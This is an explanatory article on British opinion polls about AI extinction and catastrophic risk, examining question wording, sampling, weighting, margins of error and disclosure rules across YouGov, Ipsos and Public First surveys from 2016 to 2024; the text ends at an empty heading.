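# Commercial polls of Britons on AI extinction and catastrophic risk

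## How pollsters measure belief in AI extinction

Polling companies have asked Britons, mostly since 2023, whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, bring down civilisation or escape human control. The answers vary widely. Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) reports that 19% of UK adults surveyed that September thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

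Both figures can be true, even of the same people. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty will probably call it unlikely, and may still worry about it a lot. Ipsos asked how likely extinction was, while YouGov asked about concern and about a "threat", which need not kill anyone. The two companies also recruit respondents differently, and the later survey followed two more years of AI news, so the gap alone is not evidence that Britons changed their minds.

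OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave most people their first direct experience of a capable AI system, in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Ipsos ran its survey that September, before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

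### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction means every human being dies. A catastrophe short of extinction leaves survivors. For example, terrorists might use AI to design a disease that kills a tenth of the world's population, or an attack on power grids might starve cities. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, regardless of how many die. A system could escape control and do little damage, and an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could cause a catastrophe.

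Pollsters often don't distinguish between extinction and lesser catastrophes. "A threat to humanity" could cover both, and one respondent might take "the end of civilisation" to mean ruined cities while another takes it to mean that no humans survive. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that without a definition it can be unclear how someone understood a question.

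An American survey in their review gives a sense of how much answers depend on which outcome pollsters ask about. In 2023 YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked roughly a thousand registered voters to rate their concern about various things AI might do, using the same scale for each. Half were very or extremely concerned about AI causing human extinction, while 70% of the same respondents were that concerned about AI acting against human values or intentions, which is closer to loss of control.

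### Five types of question

Pollsters have five main ways of putting such outcomes to people. The examples in the table are inventions, not real survey questions.

| Type | What the respondent does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| List question | Chooses from causes or threats on a list | Which of these could end the human race: an asteroid, a pandemic, nuclear war, AI? Pick up to two. |
| Open-ended question | Answers in their own words, with no list | What, if anything, do you think could end the human race? |
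| Likelihood question | Chooses a word such as "likely" or "unlikely" | How likely is it that AI will kill all humans this century? |
| Probability question | Gives or accepts a numerical chance | Is the chance that AI will kill all humans by 2100 at least 10%? |
| Concern question | Rates their own worry, whatever chance they give the outcome | How worried are you, if at all, that AI will kill all humans? |

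A list question suggests AI to people who might never have thought of it. But if it limits the number of choices, respondents who think AI is dangerous may still leave it out because they consider other risks, such as nuclear war, more dangerous. An open-ended question counts only people who think of AI unprompted. The result of a probability question depends heavily on the cut-off. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% counts as a "yes" if the cut-off is 1% but as a "no" if it is 10%.

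Questions about concern are the hardest to interpret. Dreksler and colleagues point out that these questions usually don't specify what the worry is about. Some respondents may take into account how unlikely the outcome seems, while others say how they would feel if it happened. A poll can therefore find that a large majority are "concerned" about an outcome most of them do not expect.

Two British government surveys from 2023, both in the same review, show how question type affects responses about a single outcome. In August and September, respondents could pick up to three of nine items as the greatest risks from AI, and 34% picked humans losing control of it. In October, respondents were asked how worried they were about losing control of power-seeking AI systems, and 61% were fairly or very worried. The wordings differed in other ways too, so question type cannot explain the whole 27-point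 gap, but British opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a month or two.

A poll result depends on its base, the group of which the percentage is a share, such as all adults or only those with an opinion. *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023), from the British Polling Council, the association of companies that publish polls, gives an example. If 60% of those with an opinion agree with something, but 30% of the whole sample said "don't know", then only 42% of the sample agreed, which is less than a majority. Many surveys on AI do not offer a "don't know" option. Dreksler and colleagues found it in only 11% of the questions in a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023. Without it, people with no opinion have to invent one or skip the question.

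### Panels and weighting

Most British polls on AI use opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers from which a pollster draws a sample for each survey. YouGov's British panel, for example, has over 400,000 active members recruited through search engines, partner websites and refer-a-friend schemes, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report*. YouGov's *Methodology* describes the rest of the process. Any adult can join, but only invited members can take a given survey. YouGov chooses them to resemble the adult population in age, gender, education and other respects. They earn points they can eventually exchange for a small amount of money. A typical survey reaches 1,000 to 2,000 people and takes one to five days.

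A random probability panel starts from addresses instead of volunteers. Ipsos (2022) took the 19% figure from its KnowledgePanel, for which it draws addresses at random from the Postcode Address File and writes to each household three times. Up to two people aged 16 or over in each household may join. Every household in the UK has a known chance of selection, and people without internet access receive a tablet, free data and technical help, according to Ipsos' *UK KnowledgePanel* page. The panel has more than 25,000 members. This is a better way to find a cross-section of the country, though it is slower and more expensive to set up, and people who refuse or ignore the letters may still differ from those who join.

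Probability samples are uncommon in studies of opinion on AI. Dreksler and colleagues could classify the samples used in 112 such studies, most of them academic. Of these, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment to make them representative, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment.

In any panel, some groups answer more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. If under-25s are 10% of adults but only 5% of a sample, each under-25 counts double and everyone else counts for about 0.95. For its December 2025 poll, YouGov weighted by age, gender, education, region and social grade. The list does not include how much time people spend online or how closely they follow technology. Volunteers for internet surveys may well be unusual in both respects,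 and either could affect their view of AI. YouGov says that weighting cannot account for characteristics left out of it.

Some respondents on volunteer panels answer dishonestly. A 2024 YouGov survey for the Bible Society put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018, with a steep rise among young people. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared results like these with surveys that draw addresses at random. In one of those surveys, British Social Attitudes, the share of churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same years. YouGov then re-examined its data and found enough fraudulent respondents to shift the main result by a few points. The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* adds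 that YouGov had failed to apply some of its anti-fraud checks properly, and that quotas combining age and ethnicity had made this survey unusually vulnerable. This does not show that polls on AI contain as much fraud.

Even a normal rate of bogus answers can distort estimates of rare beliefs. Earlier Pew research, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, found that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls gave bogus answers, which tended to be positive. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a true figure of 10% comes out at 14.5%, while a true figure of 75% comes out at about 76%. The distortion is therefore much more serious for polls in which a small minority expects extinction than for those in which a large majority is concerned. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may make the problem worse. Pew Research Center describes work by the political scientist Sean Westwood showing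 that they can fill in opt-in surveys under several false identities and evade the usual checks.

### Great Britain or the United Kingdom

Great Britain is England, Scotland and Wales, and the United Kingdom also includes Northern Ireland. Pollsters who also measure voting often leave out Northern Ireland because different parties compete there. YouGov's voting polls, for example, represent only Great Britain. Its December 2025 survey on AI covered the whole UK, although YouGov's article calls the respondents "Britons".

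Including Northern Ireland makes very little difference to results on extinction. It has about 3% of the UK's population, so even if its people differed from everyone else by 20 points, the national figure would move by only 0.6 of a point. Minimum ages also vary, with Ipsos interviewing people from 16 and YouGov from 18. In 2024, British Social Attitudes switched from surveying adults aged 18 and over in Great Britain to people aged 16 and over across the UK, according to its publisher, NatCen (2026). Such changes can slightly shift the results of a long-running survey even when nobody's opinion has changed.

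### The margin of error

A sample differs from the population by luck, and the margin of error is the range within which luck alone would usually move a result. The standard formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the result as a decimal and n is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that if a pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within this distance of the true figure.

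For a result of 17% from 2,000 people, the standard error is the square root of 0.17 × 0.83 / 2,000, or about 0.0084. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The same calculation for 19% of the 5,098 people in the Ipsos survey gives a standard error of about 0.0055 and a margin of about 1.1 points. If chance were the only source of error, the true figure in the Ipsos survey would probably lie between 18% and 20%.

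The margin of error is widest for results near 50%, where it is 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 and 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200. A comparison between two polls is subject to the sampling error of both. If two surveys of 2,000 people both find about 17%, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.3 points, so a rise from 16% to 18% could easily be noise.

True uncertainty is larger than any of these figures, partly because of weighting. When some people count double, the result depends more on fewer people. In the under-25s example, weighting leaves a sample of 2,000 with roughly the precision of 1,900. Real polls correct for several characteristics at once, which can reduce precision further. YouGov quotes a margin of roughly 4 points for a survey of 1,000, while the formula gives 3.1.

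Volunteer panels pose a more basic problem because the margin of error formula assumes a random sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), states that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in surveys. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval" for these surveys, which is also written as a plus-or-minus figure but rests on assumptions about the panel that can be difficult to check.

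Elections give a rough idea of polls' real error because the estimates can be compared with the result. The British Polling Council looked at final polls for general elections from 2001 onwards and found that 90% of the estimates of a party's share came within four points of the result. In theory, 95% of estimates from a poll of a thousand people should come within three points. Polls on AI extinction can't be checked this way, because no event will show what share of Britons believed in it in a given month. Four points is a sensible allowance for error in a single result, perhaps a generous one for answers far from 50%, but it is far too small to explain the gap between 19% and 75%.

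### Who pays, and what pollsters must disclose

YouGov's editorial staff run some surveys, but most polling is for clients, who can decide whether and how to publish the results. A campaign group that wants tighter rules on AI has an interest in alarming figures, as a technology company has in reassuring ones. The best evidence that funding biases published findings comes from medicine, but Dreksler and colleagues advise readers of AI surveys to watch for cherry-picked results and slanted wording, which can be unintentional.

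The main protection in Britain is disclosure. YouGov, Ipsos and Public First all belong to the British Polling Council, whose *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a member that publishes a poll to name the client and give the dates, method, population and sample size. Within two working days, the member must also post the full tables or supply them on request, with the exact questions in the order it asked them and details of the weighting. A client may keep a poll private, but once it publishes part of the poll, the pollster must release that part in full, along with any unpublished findings that cast doubt on it.

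Membership of the British Polling Council is not evidence of a poll's quality, because the Council does not judge wording or sampling. Its *Making A Complaint* page directs objections on those points to the Market Research Society, a professional body. A member can ask a leading question and stay within the Council's rules as long as it publishes the question.

Polling companies also disagree about how much they should have to disclose. According to the British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025*, a rule requiring pollsters to disclose all relevant questions, meant to stop clients cherry-picking, had ended up in the section on private polls by mistake. The officers wanted it to cover all polls. Members disliked the rule itself, and one argued that it would deter clients from testing their messages, but Anthony Wells of YouGov raised the danger of clients "lying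 by omission". The officers went away to redraft it.

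## YouGov on the likely causes of human extinction, 2016 to 2023

YouGov began asking Britons about AI and extinction in September 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It shows respondents a list of possible causes, from nuclear war to an alien invasion, and asks them to choose up to three that are "the most likely to cause human extinction". In 2016, 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence". The share was 7% in February 2022 and rose to 17% by mid-2023. YouGov (2023) reported that no other cause had gained over those 15 months.

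YouGov first surveyed 1,581 adults on 11 and 12 September 2016 (Field, 2016, *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes*). This source is an entry in British Religion in Numbers, an academic catalogue that presumably includes the series because one option is a religious apocalypse. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) gives the full tables for the next survey, of 1,747 adults on 21–23 January 2022. YouGov repeated the question about a month later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and again from 31 May to 1 June 2023. The last survey had a sample of 2,076 (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans*). The surveys covered Great Britain, not the whole UK, and YouGov presented them as its own research, without naming a client.

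The table shows AI beside the three leading causes. The 2016 figures for those three are from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most...*.

| Cause | Sept 2016 | Jan 2022 | Feb 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| A pandemic | 27% | 30% | about 30% | 29% |
| Robots/artificial intelligence | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% |

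Even after its rise, AI was far behind the most commonly chosen causes. Its 17% was close to the 16% who had chosen "the bees dying out" in January 2022.

The 2016 figure of 5% deserves some suspicion. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* described it as the share expecting "a robot uprising", and reported 2% each for zombies and aliens. Some of the people who chose zombies were presumably joking, and jokes and other bogus answers distort a figure of 5% much more than one of 17%. The label "robots/artificial intelligence" may also have changed its meaning. In 2016 it probably made people think of films, whereas by 2023 many respondents had used a chatbot or at least read about one.

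### What a limit of three choices measures

The question ranks causes and gives no probability for any of them. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% from nuclear war, 15% from climate change, 12% from a pandemic and 10% from AI. That person is very frightened of AI but has used up their choices on the other three. Someone else might think humanity is safe for a million years but choose AI as the most likely cause if extinction did happen. The share of Britons who think AI could kill everyone could therefore be higher or lower than 17%.

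In January 2022, 23% of respondents told YouGov that humans would never die out, but only 14% answered "don't know" when asked for the most likely causes of extinction. At least 9% of the sample must therefore have ruled out extinction and then chosen a likely cause of it.

The limit of three choices probably kept fewer people from choosing AI than one might expect. The January 2022 shares add up to 203%, or about 2.4 choices for each person who named a cause. For the average to be that low, at least a quarter of the sample must have named only one or two causes. The limit did not stop these people from choosing AI. The next survey, taken after the invasion of Ukraine, also suggests this. Nuclear war gained 18 points, while YouGov described all other causes as "effectively unchanged". If nearly everyone had already been using all three choices, other causes would have had to lose support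 for nuclear war to gain that much.

The share choosing AI is a poor guide to concern about AI, as the party breakdown for January 2022 shows. Conservative voters were the most likely to choose it as a cause of extinction, at 10%, compared with 6% of Labour voters and 3% of Liberal Democrats. But when YouGov asked whether the government should have a contingency plan for AI, 54% of Liberal Democrats said yes, against 43% of Labour voters and 39% of Conservatives. One possible reason is that only 30% of Conservatives chose climate change as a cause, compared with 61% of Labour voters and 54% of Liberal Democrats, so Conservatives who wanted to name three causes had to choose more from the rest of the list, which included AI. The sample included only 156 Liberal Democrats, so their figures are rough, but their 15-point gap with Conservatives on planning is too wide to be due to chance.

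The options also overlap. Someone who expects an AI system to start a nuclear war, or terrorists to design a disease with AI's help, could reasonably choose nuclear war or a pandemic, and their answer would not show that AI was involved.

Results also depend on how finely the pollster divides the causes. When the January 2022 survey asked whether technology or an environmental cause was more likely to lead to extinction, 51% chose an environmental cause and 27% chose technology. Nuclear war still came top of the list that followed. The answers are compatible because people who expected an environmental end could spread their choices across at least five options (climate change, asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes, solar flares and the bees), while the list had only two technological causes.

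That earlier question gave AI as an example of a dangerous technology, so respondents had seen AI mentioned before they saw the list. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) contrasts YouGov's method with that of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that asked American and Dutch respondents to name three causes in their own words.

### Extinction within a lifetime

YouGov also asked how likely it was that "a human extinction event will strike in your lifetime". In January 2022, 2% thought this very likely, 7% somewhat likely and 79% unlikely. YouGov found no increase in 2023, and gives a range of 9–11% for the share who thought it likely across the two years. The question covers extinction from any cause and does not mention AI.

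In January 2022, 13% of people aged 18 to 24 thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, against 4% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people may be more pessimistic, but they were also judging a longer period, since they have some 50 more years to live.

Even 9% may overstate how many people expected everyone to die. The same respondents had just estimated how long humans would last, and only 3% said less than 100 years. Some of the 9% may have taken an "extinction event" to mean an enormous disaster that leaves survivors, or used "likely" loosely. Others may have been among the 27% who answered "don't know" to the question about years, but still felt that something terrible was coming.

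Britons had become somewhat more pessimistic about human survival before ChatGPT was released. YouGov reported that between 2016 and January 2022, the share who thought humans would never die out fell from 30% to 23%, and the share expecting extinction within 500 years rose five points to 15%. The share choosing AI from the list of likely causes rose only two points over the same period, so fear of AI is unlikely to have been the main reason for the increased pessimism.

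After February 2022 the pattern was the opposite: AI rose ten points on the list, while expectations of extinction hardly changed. People can change their minds about the most plausible cause of extinction without thinking extinction any more probable. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a large change, may well move AI into their top three but would still call extinction in their lifetime very unlikely. Others may think AI could end humanity in a few centuries, which would affect their choices on the list but not their answer to the lifetime question.

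The share of Britons naming nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction fell from 61% to 55% between February 2022 and mid-2023. Fear of AI may therefore have grown as the fear of nuclear war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine eased somewhat.

Surveys of this size also could not detect a small rise in the number of people expecting extinction. If one in five of the additional people choosing AI had also come to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, the lifetime figure would have risen by two points. Chance alone could produce a difference of about that size between samples of 1,747 and 2,076. The surveys are therefore good evidence only against a large increase in the number expecting extinction.

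### Contingency plans

Views on what the government should do changed far more. YouGov asked whether the government should be "developing realistic contingency plans" for each threat on the list. For robots and AI, the share who said it should rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, 44% in February 2022 and 64% in 2023. Support for planning against other threats also rose after January 2022, but by much less.

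| Threat | Should have a plan, Jan 2022 | Should have a plan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 79% | 88% |
| A pandemic | 84% | 87% |
| Climate change | 81% | 82% |
| Earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis | 61% | 64% |
| Robots/artificial intelligence | 43% | 64% |
| Meteors and asteroids | 57% | 62% |

Support for a plan to deal with nuclear war rose almost entirely in the weeks after the invasion, when it reached 87%. By 2023, AI had risen to the same level as volcanoes and asteroids, which most people want the government to prepare for even though few expect to see them.

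Support for a government plan to prepare for AI rose by 37 points, almost half of it before ChatGPT. By January 2022 support had grown by 16 points, the biggest change for any threat since 2016, while the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction had gone from 5% to 7%. This early growth in support did not come mainly from a belief that AI would wipe people out.

People can want a plan for a threat without thinking it likely to cause extinction. In January 2022, 72% wanted a plan for the bees dying out, although only 16% thought this among the most likely causes of extinction. For an alien invasion, the figures were 15% and 2%. Supporting a plan requires nothing of respondents, who are told that each item is a threat before being asked about it. The question also doesn't specify that the threat is extinction. Because it followed several questions about the end of humanity, many people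 probably had extinction in mind, but someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass unemployment could sensibly say yes.

Some of the later rise may have come from people who previously had no view. In January 2022, 33% opposed a plan for AI and 24% didn't know. The increase over the next 16 months was 21 points, so undecided people could in principle account for all of it, even if no opponents changed their minds.

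Despite the support for planning, YouGov found in a separate 2023 survey that 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

### A survey taken the day after the headlines

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May 2023, and YouGov began interviewing the next day. The statement was widely covered in the news, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, responded within days that the government was "looking very carefully" at the issue. The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which were both on YouGov's list, so respondents who had seen the coverage had just read that hundreds of experts would put AI near the top of such a list.

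News can move answers to this question, as the 18-point jump for nuclear war in about a month shows. But although Covid killed millions, the share choosing a pandemic as a likely cause of extinction rose only from 27% in 2016 to 30% in January 2022, which YouGov put within the margin of error, while support for pandemic planning rose by 11 points. Perhaps living through Covid convinced people that pandemics are dangerous but survivable. The coverage of AI in May 2023, by contrast, was explicitly about extinction, as was YouGov's question.

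The statement may still have had little to do with the rise. ChatGPT had been available for six months by then, and warnings about AI had been in the papers all spring. YouGov did not run this survey between February 2022 and the end of May 2023, so its figures don't show whether the increase was gradual or a jump in the final week. In another YouGov survey that spring, only 17% (coincidentally the same figure) said their first thoughts about AI were apocalyptic.

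A reaction to headlines can also last. Fifteen months after the invasion of Ukraine, the share of Britons choosing nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction had lost only six of the 18 percentage points it gained, though the war was still going on and in the news.

YouGov asked the question in Britain again on 20–21 January 2025, in a survey of 2,225 adults (Field, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, 2025). The survey attracted attention mainly from opponents of nuclear weapons. *A wake up call for the world* (2025), from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), reported that 62% had chosen nuclear war, an increase of 19 points since 2022. The increase was 19 points from January 2022 but only one point from February 2022. Shawcroft's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for CND's London branch, rounded the figure up to two thirds.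 Neither mentioned the share choosing AI, so they don't show whether the 17% was a brief reaction to the news. YouGov also put the list to Americans in August 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

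## Public First on the probability of extinction, 2023 and 2024

Public First, a British polling and policy research company, asked people how likely they thought extinction from AI was, which YouGov's list of causes could not show. Its first poll was in March 2023, eleven weeks before YouGov's survey of that summer. Respondents could choose a number or say they didn't know, and 21% of UK adults put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years at 10% or more. In a second poll in 2024, 24% put the chance above 10% for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks.

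Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023) describe the first poll in *What does the public think about AI?*, a Public First report with the same title as the review by Dreksler and colleagues. Public First interviewed 2,003 UK adults online from 8 to 14 March and weighted the results by age, gender, region and social grade. Interviewing ended on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, eleven weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so the headlines that may have affected YouGov's results had not yet appeared. Only 32% of respondents had used ChatGPT. Asked how they felt about AI, 46% said curious and 17% said scared.

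Murphy (2023) announced the full tables in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 30 March, along with those of an American companion poll. The American tables (Public First, 2023) show each question's wording and answer options. The British wording was probably almost identical, since the reports on the two polls cover the same questions in the same order.

### Four measures in one survey

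| What Public First asked about AI | Period | UK result |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about the dangers it might cause? | Next 50 years | 49% worried |
| Is there a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown in civilisation? | Next 50 years | 20% yes |
| Is an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation among the most important risks? | None given | 29% yes |
| What is the risk that it causes human extinction? | Next 100 years | 21% said 10% or more |

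In answer to the first question, 49% of Britons said they were worried about AI and 46% said they were not. Far more were worried about a major international war (83%), nuclear war (79%), terrorism (78%) and climate change (77%). The question referred only to "potential dangers", so the 49% includes people who were thinking of dangers much milder than extinction. In the same survey, 64% expected AI to increase unemployment.

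Public First then asked which of the same dangers carried a real risk of a breakdown in human civilisation. AI came last, with 20%, behind even an asteroid strike, although more people were worried about AI than about asteroids. Perhaps respondents thought an asteroid could obviously destroy civilisation, however unlikely a strike was, whereas the dangers of AI seemed more immediate but less severe.

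People could choose as many dangers as they liked, so choosing AI did not mean leaving out another, as it could on YouGov's list. The 20% may still be too low. Dupont, Wride and Ali note, about another question in the survey, that respondents often don't tick everything they agree with when they can tick any number of answers.

The third measure asked respondents to pick up to three of seven risks from advanced AI, so it compared these risks only with each other. An AI that "tries to take over or destroy human civilisation" and misinformation each got 29%, while 49% chose unemployment and 39% chose more dangerous military robots. More people chose a hostile AI here than reported a real risk of breakdown in the previous question. Any of three differences could explain this: respondents could pick risks even if they considered AI fairly harmless overall, an attempt to take over can fail, and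 the question set no time limit.

Only the fourth question mentioned extinction. Public First asked how high people thought the risk was that "an advanced AI causes humanity to go extinct" within a century. The American tables list six possible answers (1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and over 1 in 2) and "don't know".

Some of the best-known people in AI have given estimates of 10% or more. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A respondent who gave Hinton's estimate would be among the 21%.

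### One result, two percentages

The British report gives the share who put the chance at 10% or more as 21% in its summary and 27% in its main text. Both figures come from the same answers, but the first is a share of all adults and the second is a share of those who expressed an opinion.

If the 21% of all respondents and the 27% of those with an opinion are the same people, about 22% of respondents gave no estimate. About 420 of the 2,003 respondents chose 10% or more, and 420 is 27% of about 1,560, so about 78% of the sample chose a number. Because both published percentages are rounded, the share without an estimate could be anywhere from 19% to 25%.

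Leaving out the undecided means assuming that they would have answered like everyone else. The figure for the whole population would stay at 21% if they would all have chosen less than 10%, and rise to 43% if they would all have chosen 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who can't put a number on a risk may well differ from people who can. The 21% is also the better figure to compare with YouGov's 17% and Ipsos' 19%, which are shares of whole samples too.

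The summary appears to mix percentages of all adults with percentages of those who had an opinion. It says "around half" thought extinction highly unlikely, with a chance below 1 in 100, and then gives the 21%, which is a share of all adults. The main text specifies that the half is of those with an opinion, so only about 39% of all British adults put the chance below 1 in 100, while 21% put it at 10% or more and 22% gave no estimate. The remaining 18% or so must have chosen 1 in 100, the only option in between.

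### A possible error in the 21%

The British figure may leave out the most pessimistic respondents. In the American poll, 12% chose 1 in 10, 7% chose 1 in 2 and 7% chose over 1 in 2. So 26% of all adults put the probability at 10% or more, or 36% of the 72% who had an opinion. But the American report, by Dupont, Wride, Ali and colleagues (2023), gives these shares as 19% and 26%, which match the totals without those who chose over 1 in 2.

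Leaving out the last option gives those figures. Adding only 12% and 7% gives 19% of all respondents, which is 26% of those with an opinion. The two reports share three authors and much of their text, so the British total could contain the same mistake. If it does, the true British figure is 21% plus the share who chose "over 1 in 2", which might add several points. The estimate that 22% gave no answer would not change, because the omission would reduce both British percentages in the same proportion.

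### Why sceptics thought extinction unlikely

Public First asked respondents who put the chance below 1 in 100 why they did so, and let them select several reasons. In Britain, 61% thought other things were more likely to destroy human civilisation (the American version gave climate change and nuclear war as examples). Only 12% did not believe anyone would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years. Other reasons on the American list were that an AI would be unable to defeat humanity, that it would not want to, that the idea sounded like science fiction, and that it sounded "weird".

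The most popular reason for choosing such a low number is a poor one, because someone can think nuclear war much more dangerous than AI and still give AI a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many respondents may have been ranking threats, as YouGov's question asks people to do, instead of judging the risk from AI separately. A few may have had the better argument that if a nuclear war is likely to destroy civilisation first, there may be nobody left to build a dangerous AI.

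The 12% who doubted that advanced AI would arrive are only about 5% of all adults. Some doubters may have put the chance of extinction higher or given no estimate, but other questions also suggest that many Britons took the technology seriously. In March 2023, 21% believed that an AI as smart as a human already existed. A year earlier, before ChatGPT, Public First (2022) showed UK adults a list of possible developments that included human-level AI. 22% thought it likely in their lifetime, and 20% thought it unlikely in the next century.

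Dupont, Wride and Ali call the sceptics' answers "not necessarily reassuring". That seems fair, since most sceptics accepted that advanced AI was coming, and their most common reason concerned the danger of other things rather than the safety of AI.

### How well people answer in numbers

Many people find a question about probability difficult to answer, though it looks more precise than one about worry. In the American poll, 28% said they didn't know the risk of extinction, compared with 10% to 17% on the questions about AI policy just before it. The 2022 British poll shows a similar gap. When Public First asked how much higher or lower average UK incomes would be in 2100, with answers in percentages, 24% didn't know. When it asked whether technological progress would be faster or slower this century than last, with answers in words, only 10% didn't know. The questions also differ in subject,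 so the use of numbers may not be the only reason for these gaps.

Some people who answered the question about incomes chose impossible numbers. About 4% of the sample said average incomes would fall by more than 100%, though a fall of 100% would already leave people with nothing. They made up roughly half of the only about 8% who expected any fall at all. Public First was partly to blame, because it had included the impossible answers in the list of options.

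The choice of options matters for the extinction question too. A scale that rises in large steps is useful when risks are tiny. If people could answer only in whole percentages, someone who believed the chance was 1 in 10,000 would have to say zero or exaggerate it a hundredfold. But the American scale had no zero, so anyone who thought extinction from AI was impossible had to choose 1 in 10,000 or "don't know".

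The answer options also included nothing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Someone who thought the chance was 6% would probably have chosen 1 in 10 as the nearest option, and someone who thought it was 3% could have chosen either. Some of the 21% who gave at least 10% may therefore have had a lower figure in mind.

People who answer carelessly also push the result up. Three of the six numbers were 10% or more, so a respondent who clicked on one at random had an even chance of being counted as expecting a serious risk of extinction. If 5% of the sample did this, they would account for 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. A cautious but uninformed person might aim for the middle of the scale, which here falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Someone who deliberately chose "1 in 2" might believe that extinction is as likely as not, or might mean "fifty-fifty" as a way of saying they have no idea.

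The American tables contain some direct evidence of careless answers. Among people who chose less than 1 in 100, 4% gave "I chose this by mistake" as a reason. Public First does not seem to have asked those who chose high numbers whether they had made a mistake, although errors in that smaller group would distort the result more.

Public First also asked Americans about the most important potential benefits of advanced AI. The tables show the list of risks as the available answers, and 17% chose an AI that tries to take over or destroy human civilisation. Public First may have mislabelled the tables. If it instead showed respondents the wrong list, many of them must have assumed that the question was about risks or paid no attention to it. Nothing in the British report indicates that the same thing happened in the UK.

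Almost equal shares of Britons saw a risk of civilisation breaking down and of human extinction, at 20% and 21%. One would expect a much larger share for breakdown, because many disasters could break down civilisation without killing everyone. The extinction question covered a longer period, which could explain part of this, since some people may expect the danger to come after 2073. But the number of respondents who see a "real risk" seems to depend a good deal on whether they tick a box or choose from a scale.

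### The 2024 poll

Public First polled on the subject again in spring 2024, before Rishi Sunak called that year's general election. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report the British results. Public First surveyed over 2,000 UK adults in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*. The Center is affiliated with ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation.

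A partner of this kind has more reason to want reassuring figures than frightening ones. The press release mentions that people felt more worry, anxiety and fear about AI than in the previous year, but omits the results on extinction. In the full report, 24% of adults saw a greater than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction in the next hundred years.

Public First asked about other threats in the same way, so we can check how people were using the numbers. About 34% saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction from climate change, ten points more than for superintelligence, and about 14% saw that chance from an asteroid, ten points fewer than for superintelligence.

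The asteroid figure is far too high to reflect the real risk. The impact that killed the dinosaurs happened about 66 million years ago. If impacts of that size happen about once every 66 million years, the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 660,000, and some people might survive it. The 14% of Britons who chose more than 10% therefore overestimated the risk by a factor of over 60,000.

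Some of the 14% who gave asteroids more than 10% may not have known how rare such impacts are. Others may have chosen a high number to express how terrible an impact would be, or given high numbers to every threat listed. If all of the 14% also gave superintelligence more than 10%, only 10% of adults rated superintelligence that high and asteroids lower. The overlap could be smaller, and a person who is wrong about asteroids may still have thought carefully about AI. But the 24% almost certainly includes some people who don't literally believe the number they chose.

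The threshold may also have changed slightly between the two polls, from "at least" 10% in 2023 to "greater than" 10% in 2024. If Public First used the same options both times, the second phrase should exclude everyone who chose exactly 1 in 10. In the American poll of 2023, these people were nearly half of those who chose 1 in 10 or higher. But "greater than" could equally be a loose way of saying "at least". Because of this uncertainty, and because the wording changed from "advanced AI" to "superintelligence", the three-point difference between the polls is weak evidence of a trend.

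### Supposing that someone builds a superintelligence

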